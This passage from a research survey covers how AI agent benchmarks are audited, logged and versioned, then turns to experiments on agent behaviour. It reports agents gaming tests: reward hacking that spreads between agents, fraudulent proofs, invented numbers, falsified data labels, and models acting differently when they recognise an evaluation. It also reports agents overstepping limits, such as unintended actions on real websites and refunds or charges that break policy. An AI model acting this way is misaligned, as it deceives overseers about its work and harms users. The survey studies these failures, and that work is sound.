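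Awadallah and colleagues also ran their own models three times and reported the average. Averaging reduces the variation between runs, but three runs in the same week share the same version of each website. In Pan and colleagues' tests, the spread was 1.1 to 4.0 points over three live runs of 104 tasks. The invented agent would have a spread of 3.1 points on a fixed test of that size, so live sites did not visibly add to the variation over that short period. Comparing a new score with one from a year earlier is riskier. The *RMSWeb* team avoided this in its own comparisons by running all its models in the same period, which keeps those comparisons fair even if the absolute scores later change.

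Xu and colleagues recommend publishing the test date with every score. They wrote and ran each CAP task within about a week, avoided information that changes quickly, and published when they had prepared each task. A reader also needs to know the country, the browser, how blocked tasks were handled, and which tasks were actually used. *WebFovea* suggests storing a dated screenshot with each reference answer, so that a later team can see whether the agent or the answer key was out of date.

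Maintenance can keep a benchmark usable, but it also changes the test. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) describes a maintenance plan for KNOWS, a benchmark of research tasks. Its developers promise to check 23 web addresses and 20 stored answers by hand at regular intervals, replace broken tasks, and archive each earlier version. Xue and colleagues plan to replace dead tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. Akkil and colleagues would rather remove a dead task and recalculate all earlier scores without it. This keeps old and new results comparable, but it requires every team to publish its result on each task, and the benchmark shrinks over time.

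### Effects on other people's websites

An agent that makes a mistake on a live website can affect people who never agreed to take part in the experiment. It might create an account, send a message or book a room that someone else wanted. These actions can also spoil the experiment, because the next run may start with the previous run's booking still in place.

Anthropic reported in October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Suspending access protects outsiders, but it makes a company's in-house evaluations less realistic because the company can no longer measure its agents on the live web.

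Awadallah and colleagues kept access to live websites but restricted it when they used their GPT-5.4 agent to generate training examples. A language model plays the user and answers the agent's questions, so it could accidentally approve a real purchase. Before each answer, another model checks whether the agent is asking about something with real consequences, such as registering an account, paying, posting in public or entering identity details. If so, the software stops and discards the attempt. The check would not catch an agent that submits a form without asking first.

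Most live benchmarks avoid the problem by leaving such tasks out. Xu and colleagues, for example, excluded tasks that involve spending real money, sending emails or using a private account. As a result, live tests mostly measure searching and filtering, while the tasks where an error would do the most damage are tested mainly on copies. More than a third of WebHarbor's tasks make a lasting change to the site, such as a booking or a new account setting, which the tester can undo in about seven seconds. Its developers warn that strong results on WebHarbor don't guarantee safe behaviour on live websites, and recommend further testing and safeguards before anyone uses such an agent there.

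## Audits of benchmarks, run logs and published papers

A task can be unfair even when its environment is kept fixed. If a test checks for something missing from the instructions, a capable agent can fail it in every run. These consistent failures add nothing to the variation between runs, so repeating the runs makes the score look reliable without revealing that it is too low. To find such errors, researchers audit tasks and graders, read run logs, and check what papers report about their experiments.

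### Tasks that fail correct work

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and stopped reporting scores on it. The audit covered the 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The auditors judged 59.4 percent of the 138 problems faulty.

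In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests require details specific to the developers' own fix. One task is to make a diagram tool in the code checker Pylint read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails with an import error. In another 18.8 percent, the tests check behavior that the task description leaves out. For example, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems in a single change. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

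The faulty problems number 82, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark. That is a minimum, because the auditors did not review the other 362 problems. Faults like these also make agents harder to tell apart. If a share $b$ of the tasks is impossible for everyone, the difference between two agents shrinks by the factor $1-b$, and so does the variance between runs. The number of runs needed depends on the variance divided by the square of the difference, so it grows by the factor

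$$\frac{1}{1-b}$$

If all 82 problems were impossible, a team would need about 20 percent more runs to detect the same improvement.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer coding tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of that benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and past attempts. AI agents that could run the code reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Software engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, with five engineers per task, and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

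Models can still pass some of the broken tasks. In some, the tests check too little, which makes the tasks easier to pass. Even excluding those, the two reviews found faults that penalise correct work in 23 to 25 percent of the benchmark. If no model could pass the tasks with these faults, no score could exceed 77 percent, but the best model had already reached 80.3 percent. Models must have passed some of them, perhaps by guessing the unstated requirement or remembering it from training. Subtracting the broken tasks from the maximum score therefore does not give the highest score a model can achieve.

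Buchanan and colleagues checked Terminal-Bench 2.0 with automated tests and a language model as judge, found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, and released the repaired tasks as version 2.1. Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 points, or about 11 tasks. Changing an agent's scaffold could lower its score on version 2.1 by more, 29.9 points, but the difference between versions is still large enough to mislead anyone who compares one agent's score on 2.0 with another's on 2.1.

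The order of the agents hardly changed. The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings, which is 1 when they are identical, was 0.958. With 19 agents and no ties, the squared changes in rank therefore add up to 48. If no agent had moved more than one place, the sum would be at most 18, so at least one agent moved two places or more. The old ranking was good enough to separate strong agents from weak ones, but not always to separate agents with similar ranks.

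The repairs also changed estimates of how efficiently each agent used tokens. On the repaired tasks, 28.8 percent of the tokens counted toward failed attempts in version 2.0 went into work confirmed as solvable in version 2.1. Some agents used fewer tokens for what they achieved than version 2.0 had suggested, and others used more.

Tau-bench's airline section has the largest share of faulty tasks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline policy that the agent had to follow. In eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous, and in the other eight the database or the grading was wrong. Without these tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent.

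The implied average pass^5 on the 25 excluded tasks is only 1.6 percent. Removing the half of a benchmark that agents almost never pass will nearly double the average whether those tasks are faulty or merely hard, so the result depends on the auditors' judgement of each task. That judgement has some independent support, because Kirgis and colleagues discovered after finishing their audit that another team had already reported many of the same faults.

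### Where auditors look

| Benchmark | Auditors | Tasks reviewed | Judged faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 138 of 500, those o3 did not solve consistently | 82 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | 286 of 731, those an automatic filter flagged | 200 (agents), 249 (people) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Buchanan and colleagues | 89, with automated checks | 28 |
| tau-bench airline | Kirgis and colleagues | 50, with a method developed on tasks most agents failed | 25 |

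These shares can't be compared as measures of quality, because each team chose its tasks and defined a fault in its own way. Two of the audits also started from failures. OpenAI used o3's failures on SWE-bench Verified. Kirgis and colleagues developed their criteria on tasks with success rates below 5 percent and on tasks where stronger agents did relatively worse. The second pattern suggests a faulty task, since a better agent should not do worse on a fair one.

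Auditing failed runs is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it misses tests that are too lenient because agents pass them, so the resulting corrections tend to raise scores. In a review of SWE-Bench Pro that looked for both faults, the reviewing agents named weak tests as the main fault in 4.1 percent of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4 percent, the largest disagreement between the two groups. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a finding that a project's maintainers would reject half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass. Maintainers care about style as well as correctness, so half the passes aren't necessarily wrong, but the finding suggests that audits of failures catch only part of the problem.

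Reviewers could balance this with little work by checking a random sample of the tasks that agents pass. If they checked 60 and found no weak tests, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the passed tasks had them.

### Answers that leak

Faulty tests lower scores, and contamination from training data raises them. The two can interact, because a model that has memorized the original fix has its greatest advantage on tasks where the tests are unfair. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems, worth 6.2 points, that its auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

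OpenAI checked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 prompt three other models about every problem. It gave GPT-5 the answers and 15 turns to vary its approach. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and where the evidence looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5's prompts had not contained the answer. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem's description and fix from its ID alone.

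The test shows that all three models had seen some of the problems. OpenAI published examples but no counts, so it is unclear how many problems they had seen or how many points this added to their scores. The same method found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model could reproduce a complete fix.

An agent with internet access can also find answers during the test. While compiling the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, where an agent came across the correct answer on the dataset site Hugging Face or in a paper about the benchmark. In one case GPT-4.1 found the answer in a paper's summary but decided to solve the task itself, and in another Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried on without using the answer. In Liu and Han's coding experiment, some models often fetched the official fix until the team cut off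 internet access. Cutting off access isn't always enough, because some repositories contained later versions of their own code, and agents found the fix in the version history.

Even a benchmark's official software can leak answers. Tau-bench comes with a scaffold that shows the model a few worked examples before each task. Kapoor and colleagues used it for all their tau-bench tests and spent about $1,000 before they discovered that the examples file included tasks from the test itself. They discarded every score from that scaffold. Repeating the runs would probably not have revealed the leak, because the new scores would also have been inflated, probably with a normal spread.

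### What logs add to a score

The team found the leak by reading its logs. Kapoor and colleagues used a tool called Docent to have a language model search 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks for behaviour they had described in written rules. After removing tau-bench, they kept 1,634 transcripts for their analysis of failures.

Some apparent successes came from shortcuts. On CORE-Bench, where agents have to reproduce published results, DeepSeek V3 typed invented numbers into a script that would not run. In another case, o4-mini could not run a simulation comparing methods of scheduling computing jobs, so it guessed which method would use the most energy based on how such methods usually behave. A grader that checks only the final answer can't distinguish a correct guess from a reproduction.

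Many failures had little to do with the agent's ability. Kapoor and colleagues looked for *environmental barriers*, such as a browser crash, a missing software package or a search tool that refused further requests. In their summary, they report finding these barriers in roughly 40 percent of failed tasks, though the share varied between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Failed tasks with a barrier | Successful tasks with a barrier |
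|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 56.4% | 2.3% |
| SciCode | 43.8% | 28.0% |
| CORE-Bench | 40.3% | 10.6% |

The AssistantBench row is little help in judging whether barriers cause failure, because the rule there counted a barrier only if the agent never gave a final answer, and an attempt with no answer can hardly succeed. On SciCode, where agents write scientific programs, agents had met barriers in more than a quarter of the attempts that passed at least part of a task, so a barrier often doesn't stop them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that fixing a barrier might only expose the next error. Testing this would require restarting the attempt from that point with the fault repaired, which they could not afford.

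In 62.8 percent of failed CORE-Bench tasks, the agent's report file had the wrong labels or the wrong type of data, such as text instead of a number, so a task could have failed even if the analysis was right. But the log reader also flagged 28.1 percent of successful tasks for this fault, so either the grader accepted some of these errors or the log reader was too strict.

AssistantBench's instructions were to leave the answer blank if the agent could not find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to write an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Claude Opus 4 explained what was missing and marked the attempt as unsuccessful, and the grader counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

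Researchers can also use logs to tell harmless failures from harmful ones. An agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a customer's credit card number both score zero. In the tau-bench logs, one agent refunded $200 instead of $100, and another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Kirgis and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5 on the corrected airline tasks, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy about four times as often. Only 13 tasks tested this, so the ratio is rough.

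### Checking the log reader

A language model that reads logs can make mistakes, just as other graders can. Kapoor and colleagues had people check samples of the attempts it flagged. The reviewers agreed with 87 percent of 49 flags on AssistantBench, all 31 on CORE-Bench and 94 percent of 36 on tau-bench. These checks covered whether agents had followed instructions and verified their own work. The team reports no such check for barriers or shortcuts. It also did not measure how many cases the model missed, because that would have meant reading long, unflagged transcripts, so the eight leaked answers are best read as a minimum.

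Judging whether an agent obeyed a policy seems particularly hard. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares four automatic evaluators with human labels on the same 2,160 conversations from tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. The evaluators were given different information, and each tended to err in its own consistent direction. None of those that judged policy compliance did better than a simple baseline. The 94 percent agreement on tau-bench doesn't contradict this, since it covers only a narrower fault in attempts that the log reader had already flagged.

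Kirgis and colleagues recommend first deciding what the analysis is for, because this determines which errors matter. Someone looking for cases where an agent deleted a database can easily dismiss false alarms but must not miss a real case, while someone estimating how a habit affects success needs to control both kinds of error. The analyst should then check that the logs include everything relevant, such as the full instructions, and test the labels against human judgement on attempts that weren't used to write the labelling rules. Finally, the analyst should compare how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed attempts. If agents cheat almost only in attempts that fail, cheating hasn't inflated the score. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also starts with the purpose. It demonstrates the approach on Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, where the aim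 was to check that the evaluation had worked as intended.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not make these audits unnecessary, because nobody can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. It is reasonable to judge a finished product only by whether the agent succeeded, but benchmark results have to be useful for predicting how the agent will do elsewhere. An agent that copied the answer from a dataset page will not find a page with the answer to a customer's problem.

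Cost is the more difficult objection. Some trajectories run to a million tokens, and having a strong model read them several times uses money that could pay for more runs or more tasks. Kirgis and colleagues argue that researchers learn more from reading a small set of logs closely than from extra runs, but they don't measure this. The better use of money probably depends on the research question. Reading a few logs before the main experiment could have saved Kapoor and colleagues most of their $1,000. But a team that already trusts its tasks and wants to detect a 2-point improvement needs more runs.

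### What papers leave out

Audits of papers test whether a reader could repeat the experiment. In an early audit, *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues tried to reproduce published results on WebArena and HumanEval. They found widespread problems, including the dropped tasks and incorrectly marked failures described earlier, and concluded that these errors inflated accuracy.

They also reran three elaborate coding agents from 2023 and 2024 on HumanEval, five times each, alongside some very simple ones. One simple agent, "warming", asks GPT-4 again at a slightly higher temperature if its program fails the example tests, up to five times. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best elaborate agent. Two of the elaborate agents, Reflexion and LDB, cost over 50 percent more than warming, and the third, LATS, cost over 50 times more. None of the original papers had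 reported cost as a main result, so readers could not tell whether the agents' accuracy came from their planning and debugging methods or from paying for more attempts.

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) scores disclosure in twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four for plain question answering. Each paper received 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none in each of five fields. Moghadasi and Ghaderi did the audit after seeing two reports give scores about ten points apart for the same model on SWE-bench Verified. After an afternoon's reading, they still couldn't tell which score to cite.

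| Field | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | 0.44 | does not apply |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The scaffold field, which static benchmarks don't have, slightly raises the agent average, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest the opposite. Without that field, the agent papers would average 0.36. The cost field explains more of the gap between agent papers and static benchmarks. Without it, the averages would be 0.47 and 0.71, respectively.

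A single auditor scored every paper in one pass, and some marks look inconsistent. MBPP, a set of short programming problems, got full marks for cost because its paper reports the computing used for training, but SWE-bench got zero even though its paper also reports training time. SWE-bench lost half a mark for model settings partly because its paper doesn't name the software that ran one of the models, while AgentBench got full marks with the same omission. The OSWorld and MLE-bench papers did not load in the web format the auditor used, so their scores come from the abstracts and code repositories, and some of the missing details may be in the papers themselves.

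Because there were only eight agent papers, a few such changes would shift the averages noticeably. Two findings are less sensitive to judgement. No agent paper gave the token counts, running time or dollar cost of its tests, and none identified the exact container it used. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements.

The audit covers the papers that introduced benchmarks, not later papers that report scores on them. The original HumanEval paper scored 0.75, one of the highest marks, but Kapoor and colleagues found serious problems in how later teams had used the benchmark. Even when a benchmark is fully documented, later teams can change the test without saying so.

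### Pinned containers and automatic records

Because the faults were omissions, Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend that the evaluation harness record the details automatically instead of leaving reviewers to ask for them. Their template is a small file that the harness saves with each result. It lists the benchmark version and number of tasks, the scaffold and its tools, the model, the date, the number of attempts per task, the cost, and a count of each type of failure. They supply additions of about 30 lines each that make two existing agent programs produce this file. A checking script catches missing fields but would accept an impossible value, such as a temperature of 999.

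The template also identifies the container by its *digest*, a code calculated from the container's contents. Several of the eight agent papers instead give a *tag*, a name such as "latest", and many give neither. The owner can later attach the same tag to a different container, so two teams that follow the same instructions a year apart may get different software. A digest prevents this unless the task downloads more packages while it runs.

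The published example still omits details that experiments have shown to matter. It has no entry for memory or processor limits, although Anthropic found a 6-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between strict limits and no limits. It also has room for only one main score, with no entry for the spread between runs. Readers may therefore be unable to tell whether a 2-point gain is real, even if a team fills in every field.

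### Public logs and private answers

Published trajectories let outsiders find errors that the original team missed. Kapoor and colleagues released all of theirs, and Kirgis and colleagues note that the leaderboards for SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun releasing trajectories too. The tools are getting easier to use. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge and Jibbscript, 2026) describes running six open models on an engineering benchmark using only Hugging Face's servers, which also stored the traces. Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues (2026) argue in a companion guide, *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, that private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder to scrutinise or build on.

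But public logs can spoil a benchmark, because they contain its tasks and often correct solutions, which may end up in training data or in an agent's search results. Companies also worry about trade secrets and users' privacy. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access, and OpenAI suggests protecting published datasets with passwords. Controlled access keeps answers out of search engines, but it lets the owner decide who may check the results. Kirgis and colleagues also want a public register of known faults for each benchmark, since reports are now scattered across papers, blogs and social media.

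### Version numbers that say what to redo

Whenever a benchmark task is repaired, someone has to decide what to do with the old scores. Terminal-Bench addressed this in version 4.0, released in August 2026, by adopting three-part version numbers, such as 4.0.0. Users can tell how much work to repeat from which of the three numbers changes.

| Number that changes | Typical change | Old results |
|---|---|---|
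| First | New tasks, instructions, tools or resource limits | Run the agents again |
| Second | A grader that was too strict or that agents could exploit | Grade the saved work again |
| Third | Documentation, or fixing the version of outside software | Keep them |

A full run of SWE-bench Verified can cost hundreds of dollars, while regrading needs only a few hours of ordinary computing to rerun the tests. Regrading is possible only if the team saved each agent's final work, or the whole container when the grader inspects files and running programs. In the third category, fixing the version of outside software ensures that future runs use the same one, but earlier agents may have worked with different versions.

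Of the eight tasks that version 4.0 removed, two were too easy, two led models to refuse, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. A task counted as too easy if every model in the latest generation solved it five times out of five. Dropping such tasks makes the benchmark cheaper to run without losing information about the best agents, but it lowers everyone's score. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and the developers remove two that every agent solves, the same agent's score falls from 60 to 59.2 percent.

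## Experiments and field observations on how agents behave

Repairing a benchmark gives a better measure of how often an agent succeeds, but it doesn't show how the agent behaves during a task, such as whether it follows the rules when breaking them would raise its score. Some researchers study this behavior by running experiments that change one thing at a time, and others by reading records of agents at work.

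### An experiment on cheating that spreads

Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another, and reports 17 experiments with six commercial models in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). *Reward hacking* means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem whose test file contained one wrong expected value, so every correct program failed one test. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told an agent that could not finish to write "ABORT" and explain why. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by making the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer only for that input.

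Agents in a team could also open a shared record of their teammates' code. The software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise, so it accepted cheats and rejected correct programs. In several experiments, Vaid planted a record containing a cheat that an agent had written in an earlier experiment, then changed one feature of that record at a time.

The table shows the share of agents that cheated, with 78 agents behind each figure.

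| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The contrast was larger in teams of live agents, where 94 percent cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent of those whose record held only honest work. But Vaid did not choose which of these agents saw a cheat. About a third of them (133 of 408) had cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. At that rate, all 15 teammates of an agent in a team of 16 would be honest only about 0.3 percent of the time. Purely honest records therefore probably came mostly from teams of four and from problems on which agents seldom cheat anyway. The rise from 44 to 96 percent is a sounder estimate for GPT-5.6 Luna because Vaid decided what the record contained in that experiment.

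The first-round cheating came from a sentence telling teams that the software would accept any code that passed the visible tests. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given it. Another laboratory could get a very different starting rate by wording its instructions slightly differently.

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying: the "accepted" label may act as permission, or the record may simply supply a method that works. Both seem to contribute. When Vaid added a note that an audit had later overturned the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent, although the method was still visible. But most still copied, and removing the labels alone only reduced the number of copiers from 81 to 74 out of 84.

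In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid thinks this suggests that rejection offers little protection. However, the experiment had no matching control group of agents that saw no cheats. Elsewhere in the study, such agents cheated in 0 to 44 percent of cases.

Warnings worked better before the record showed a cheat as accepted. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, a chat message from an honest agent naming the faulty test reduced cheating from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 percent cheated despite the warning. Cheating also carried over to a second problem with an empty record. Among agents that continued in the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32 percent of those that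 had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the cheat. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and about four fifths of all the agents ran on it, so most of the detailed findings are about that model.

### Preregistration and assignment

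Before each experiment, Vaid stored a written protocol that fixed the sample size, the main outcome, the comparisons, the analysis code and a predicted range for the result, a practice called *preregistration*. Without it, a researcher can look at many outcomes and report only the one that came out well, and readers cannot tell how many others the researcher checked.

The protocols do not cover the pooled analysis, which Vaid planned after the experiments. In that analysis, the odds of cheating were 119 times higher for agents that saw an accepted cheat; with a second pooling method, they were 63 times higher. The protocols are in the project's own repository, which Vaid will release with the published article. Until then, outsiders cannot check that each protocol was written before its data were collected, as a public registry would allow them to.

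In experiments on people, researchers assign participants to groups at random so that differences between individuals even out. Fresh copies of one model start out identical, so Vaid could balance the groups directly. Most conditions used the same 14 problems with six new agents on each, and nothing about an agent could influence which record it received. Randomising session order is still useful with a hosted model, since the provider might change something between conditions.

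Observations of real incidents are not protected from selection effects. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents shared exploits on a message board. The agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Those who read it were therefore not typical, and nobody can tell how much the board changed their behaviour.

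Google DeepMind observed a group of theorem-proving agents in a set-up closer to Vaid's. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good technique found fraudulent proofs. The shared library and automatic acceptance match Vaid's record, which makes it more believable that the mechanism operates outside the laboratory. But there was no comparison group without a library, so the observation doesn't show how many agents would have cheated without one.

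### Agents in a group are not separate observations

Vaid's largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents each. In each network, one agent was a planted cheater, 64 were planted honest agents, and the other 191 were live. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels, and worked on the same problem over several rounds. On the first of two problems, cheating reached 30 percent after three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent and 12 percent when they posted warnings.

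Agents in the same network influence one another, so a chance event early on can raise or lower the result for all 191. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the *design effect*,

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of agents in a network and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two agents in it. The 30 and 12 percent figures each come from four networks, or 764 live agents. If those agents were independent, the difference of 18 points would have a standard error of about 2 points. With an assumed correlation of 0.1, $D$ is 20, and the 764 agents carry only as much information as 38 independent ones. The standard error rises to about 9 points, and with eight networks in all, an 18-point difference could then be due to chance. Vaid's standard test compares agents working on the same problem and makes no allowance for networks.

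Smaller networks would make better use of the same budget. Forty-eight networks of 16 live agents have about as many agents in total as four networks of 191, and at the same correlation they provide as much information as about 300 independent agents. But they couldn't show how far a cheat spreads.

The remaining four networks worked on the second problem. Nobody cheated there, although the planted cheater was present in every round. The finding that cheating spreads through large networks therefore rests on one programming problem.

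The total of 20,111 also overstates the number of agents, because it counts an agent again in every round. There were at most about 12,400 separate agents. Most of the other experiments do not have the dependence problem, because each agent worked alone with a fixed record and could not affect others.

### When a model recognises the test

Some models notice that they are being tested, which may change their behaviour. In tests by Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deception in AI models, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. That many runs gives a precise estimate of the rate, between about 0.10 and 0.27 percent. But Apollo does not regard its low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Apollo had only three days for testing, and the model often wrote in its reasoning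 that it was being evaluated.

A simple calculation shows why more runs do not help. Let $a$ be the share of attempts in which the model recognises the test, $p_t$ its rate of rule-breaking in those attempts, and $p_u$ its rate in the others. The measured rate is

$$r = a\,p_t + (1-a)\,p_u$$

If a model breaks a rule in 2 percent of the attempts it recognises as tests and 10 percent of the others, and it recognises half of all attempts as tests, the measured rate is 6 percent. Every laboratory that repeats the test will get about 6 percent, but users will see nearly 10 percent because their tasks rarely look like tests.

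How often models mention being tested depends heavily on the test. Apollo used six artificial scenarios. OpenAI also ran a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from its staff. OpenAI kept each real conversation up to the last step and had the new model write the next turn, while another model imitated the tools.

| Model | Setting | Reasoning mentions a test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, highest reasoning effort | Apollo's scenarios | 50.6% |
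| GPT-6 Astra, second-highest effort | Apollo's scenarios | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5, second-highest effort | Apollo's scenarios | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work | 2.8% |
| Several models | The original coding work | 0.76% |

The figures also differ between reports. Forkast, a trade news site, gives Apollo's earlier rate for a version of GPT-5.5 as 43 percent, compared with 27.7 percent in the table. In an unrelated test of whether models disclose what influenced their answers, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports rates below 5 percent in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

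Models do not always write down that they suspect a test, as Anthropic noted of its model Mythos 5 in June 2026, so the company also examines the model's internal activity. For Claude Mythos 5.2, this examination linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, but objects that they do not show how much the recognition changed the model's behaviour or in which direction.

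### Estimating the effect of recognition

The easiest way to estimate how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour is to compare attempts where the model mentions a test with attempts where it doesn't. OpenAI used a version of this check in its simulation. GPT-6 Astra received 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and 57 percent fewer on tasks where neither model mentioned a test. The check can't detect when a model recognises a test without mentioning it. The two kinds of attempt may also differ in other ways, since a strange task might make a model both suspect a test and act more carefully.

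Adding a sentence to the prompt is a better test of cause and effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice told models that their environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of attempts without that sentence and 7 percent with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that a similar note about testing greatly reduced a bias in models' answers.

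A null result is harder to interpret. The added sentence may make no difference because the model behaves the same in tests as it does elsewhere, or because it had already recognised the test.

Researchers can also insert or delete remarks about testing in a model's reasoning, then let the model continue from there. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the results as mixed. In one study, reasoning about being tested made models take fewer covert actions, while another found little effect on models with public weights. Other researchers alter the model's internal activity directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one such experiment, in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

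In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared test results with usage records at OpenAI to study how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models behaved worse in tests than in comparable production situations, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when watched. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. A model's behaviour may therefore depend more on what it thinks a test is for than on whether it recognises the test.

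### Public records of real coding sessions

Records of ordinary use largely avoid this problem. The most open collection is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which gathers sessions from public code repositories whose developers chose to install Entire.io. This tool saves each conversation with a coding agent and links it to the resulting *commit*, or saved change. The first release, in April 2026, had about 6,000 sessions. The September version has almost 18,000 from 707 repositories, with 2 million tool calls.

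Baumann and colleagues measured how much of the agents' code ended up in commits, how often users interrupted the agents and how often the agents asked a question. They used a language model, checked against human labels, to classify whether a user's next message corrected or rejected the agent's work. About 59 percent of the code ended up in commits, and users interrupted the agent or corrected or rejected its work in half of all turns.

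Anyone can download the data, but results depend on the version. Because the dataset is growing, a team needs the exact snapshot to reproduce a number. In the April release, only 44 percent of the code survived. Agents may have improved since then, but the number of repositories also more than tripled, and the share of sessions from Anthropic's Claude Code fell from 85 to 69 percent. The size of the early release also varies between papers. *RealSWE* (2026) used a snapshot of 5,851 sessions, while *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) used 5,785 and combined them with 14,789 from a second logging tool.

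Selection bias is harder to fix. The dataset leaves out sessions in which the user gave up on the agent's work and committed nothing. The average success rating is 73 out of 100, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would fall to 59 if these missing sessions made up a fifth of all sessions and each scored zero. About 16 percent of the sessions in the dataset come from Entire.io's own repository, and none involve company code.

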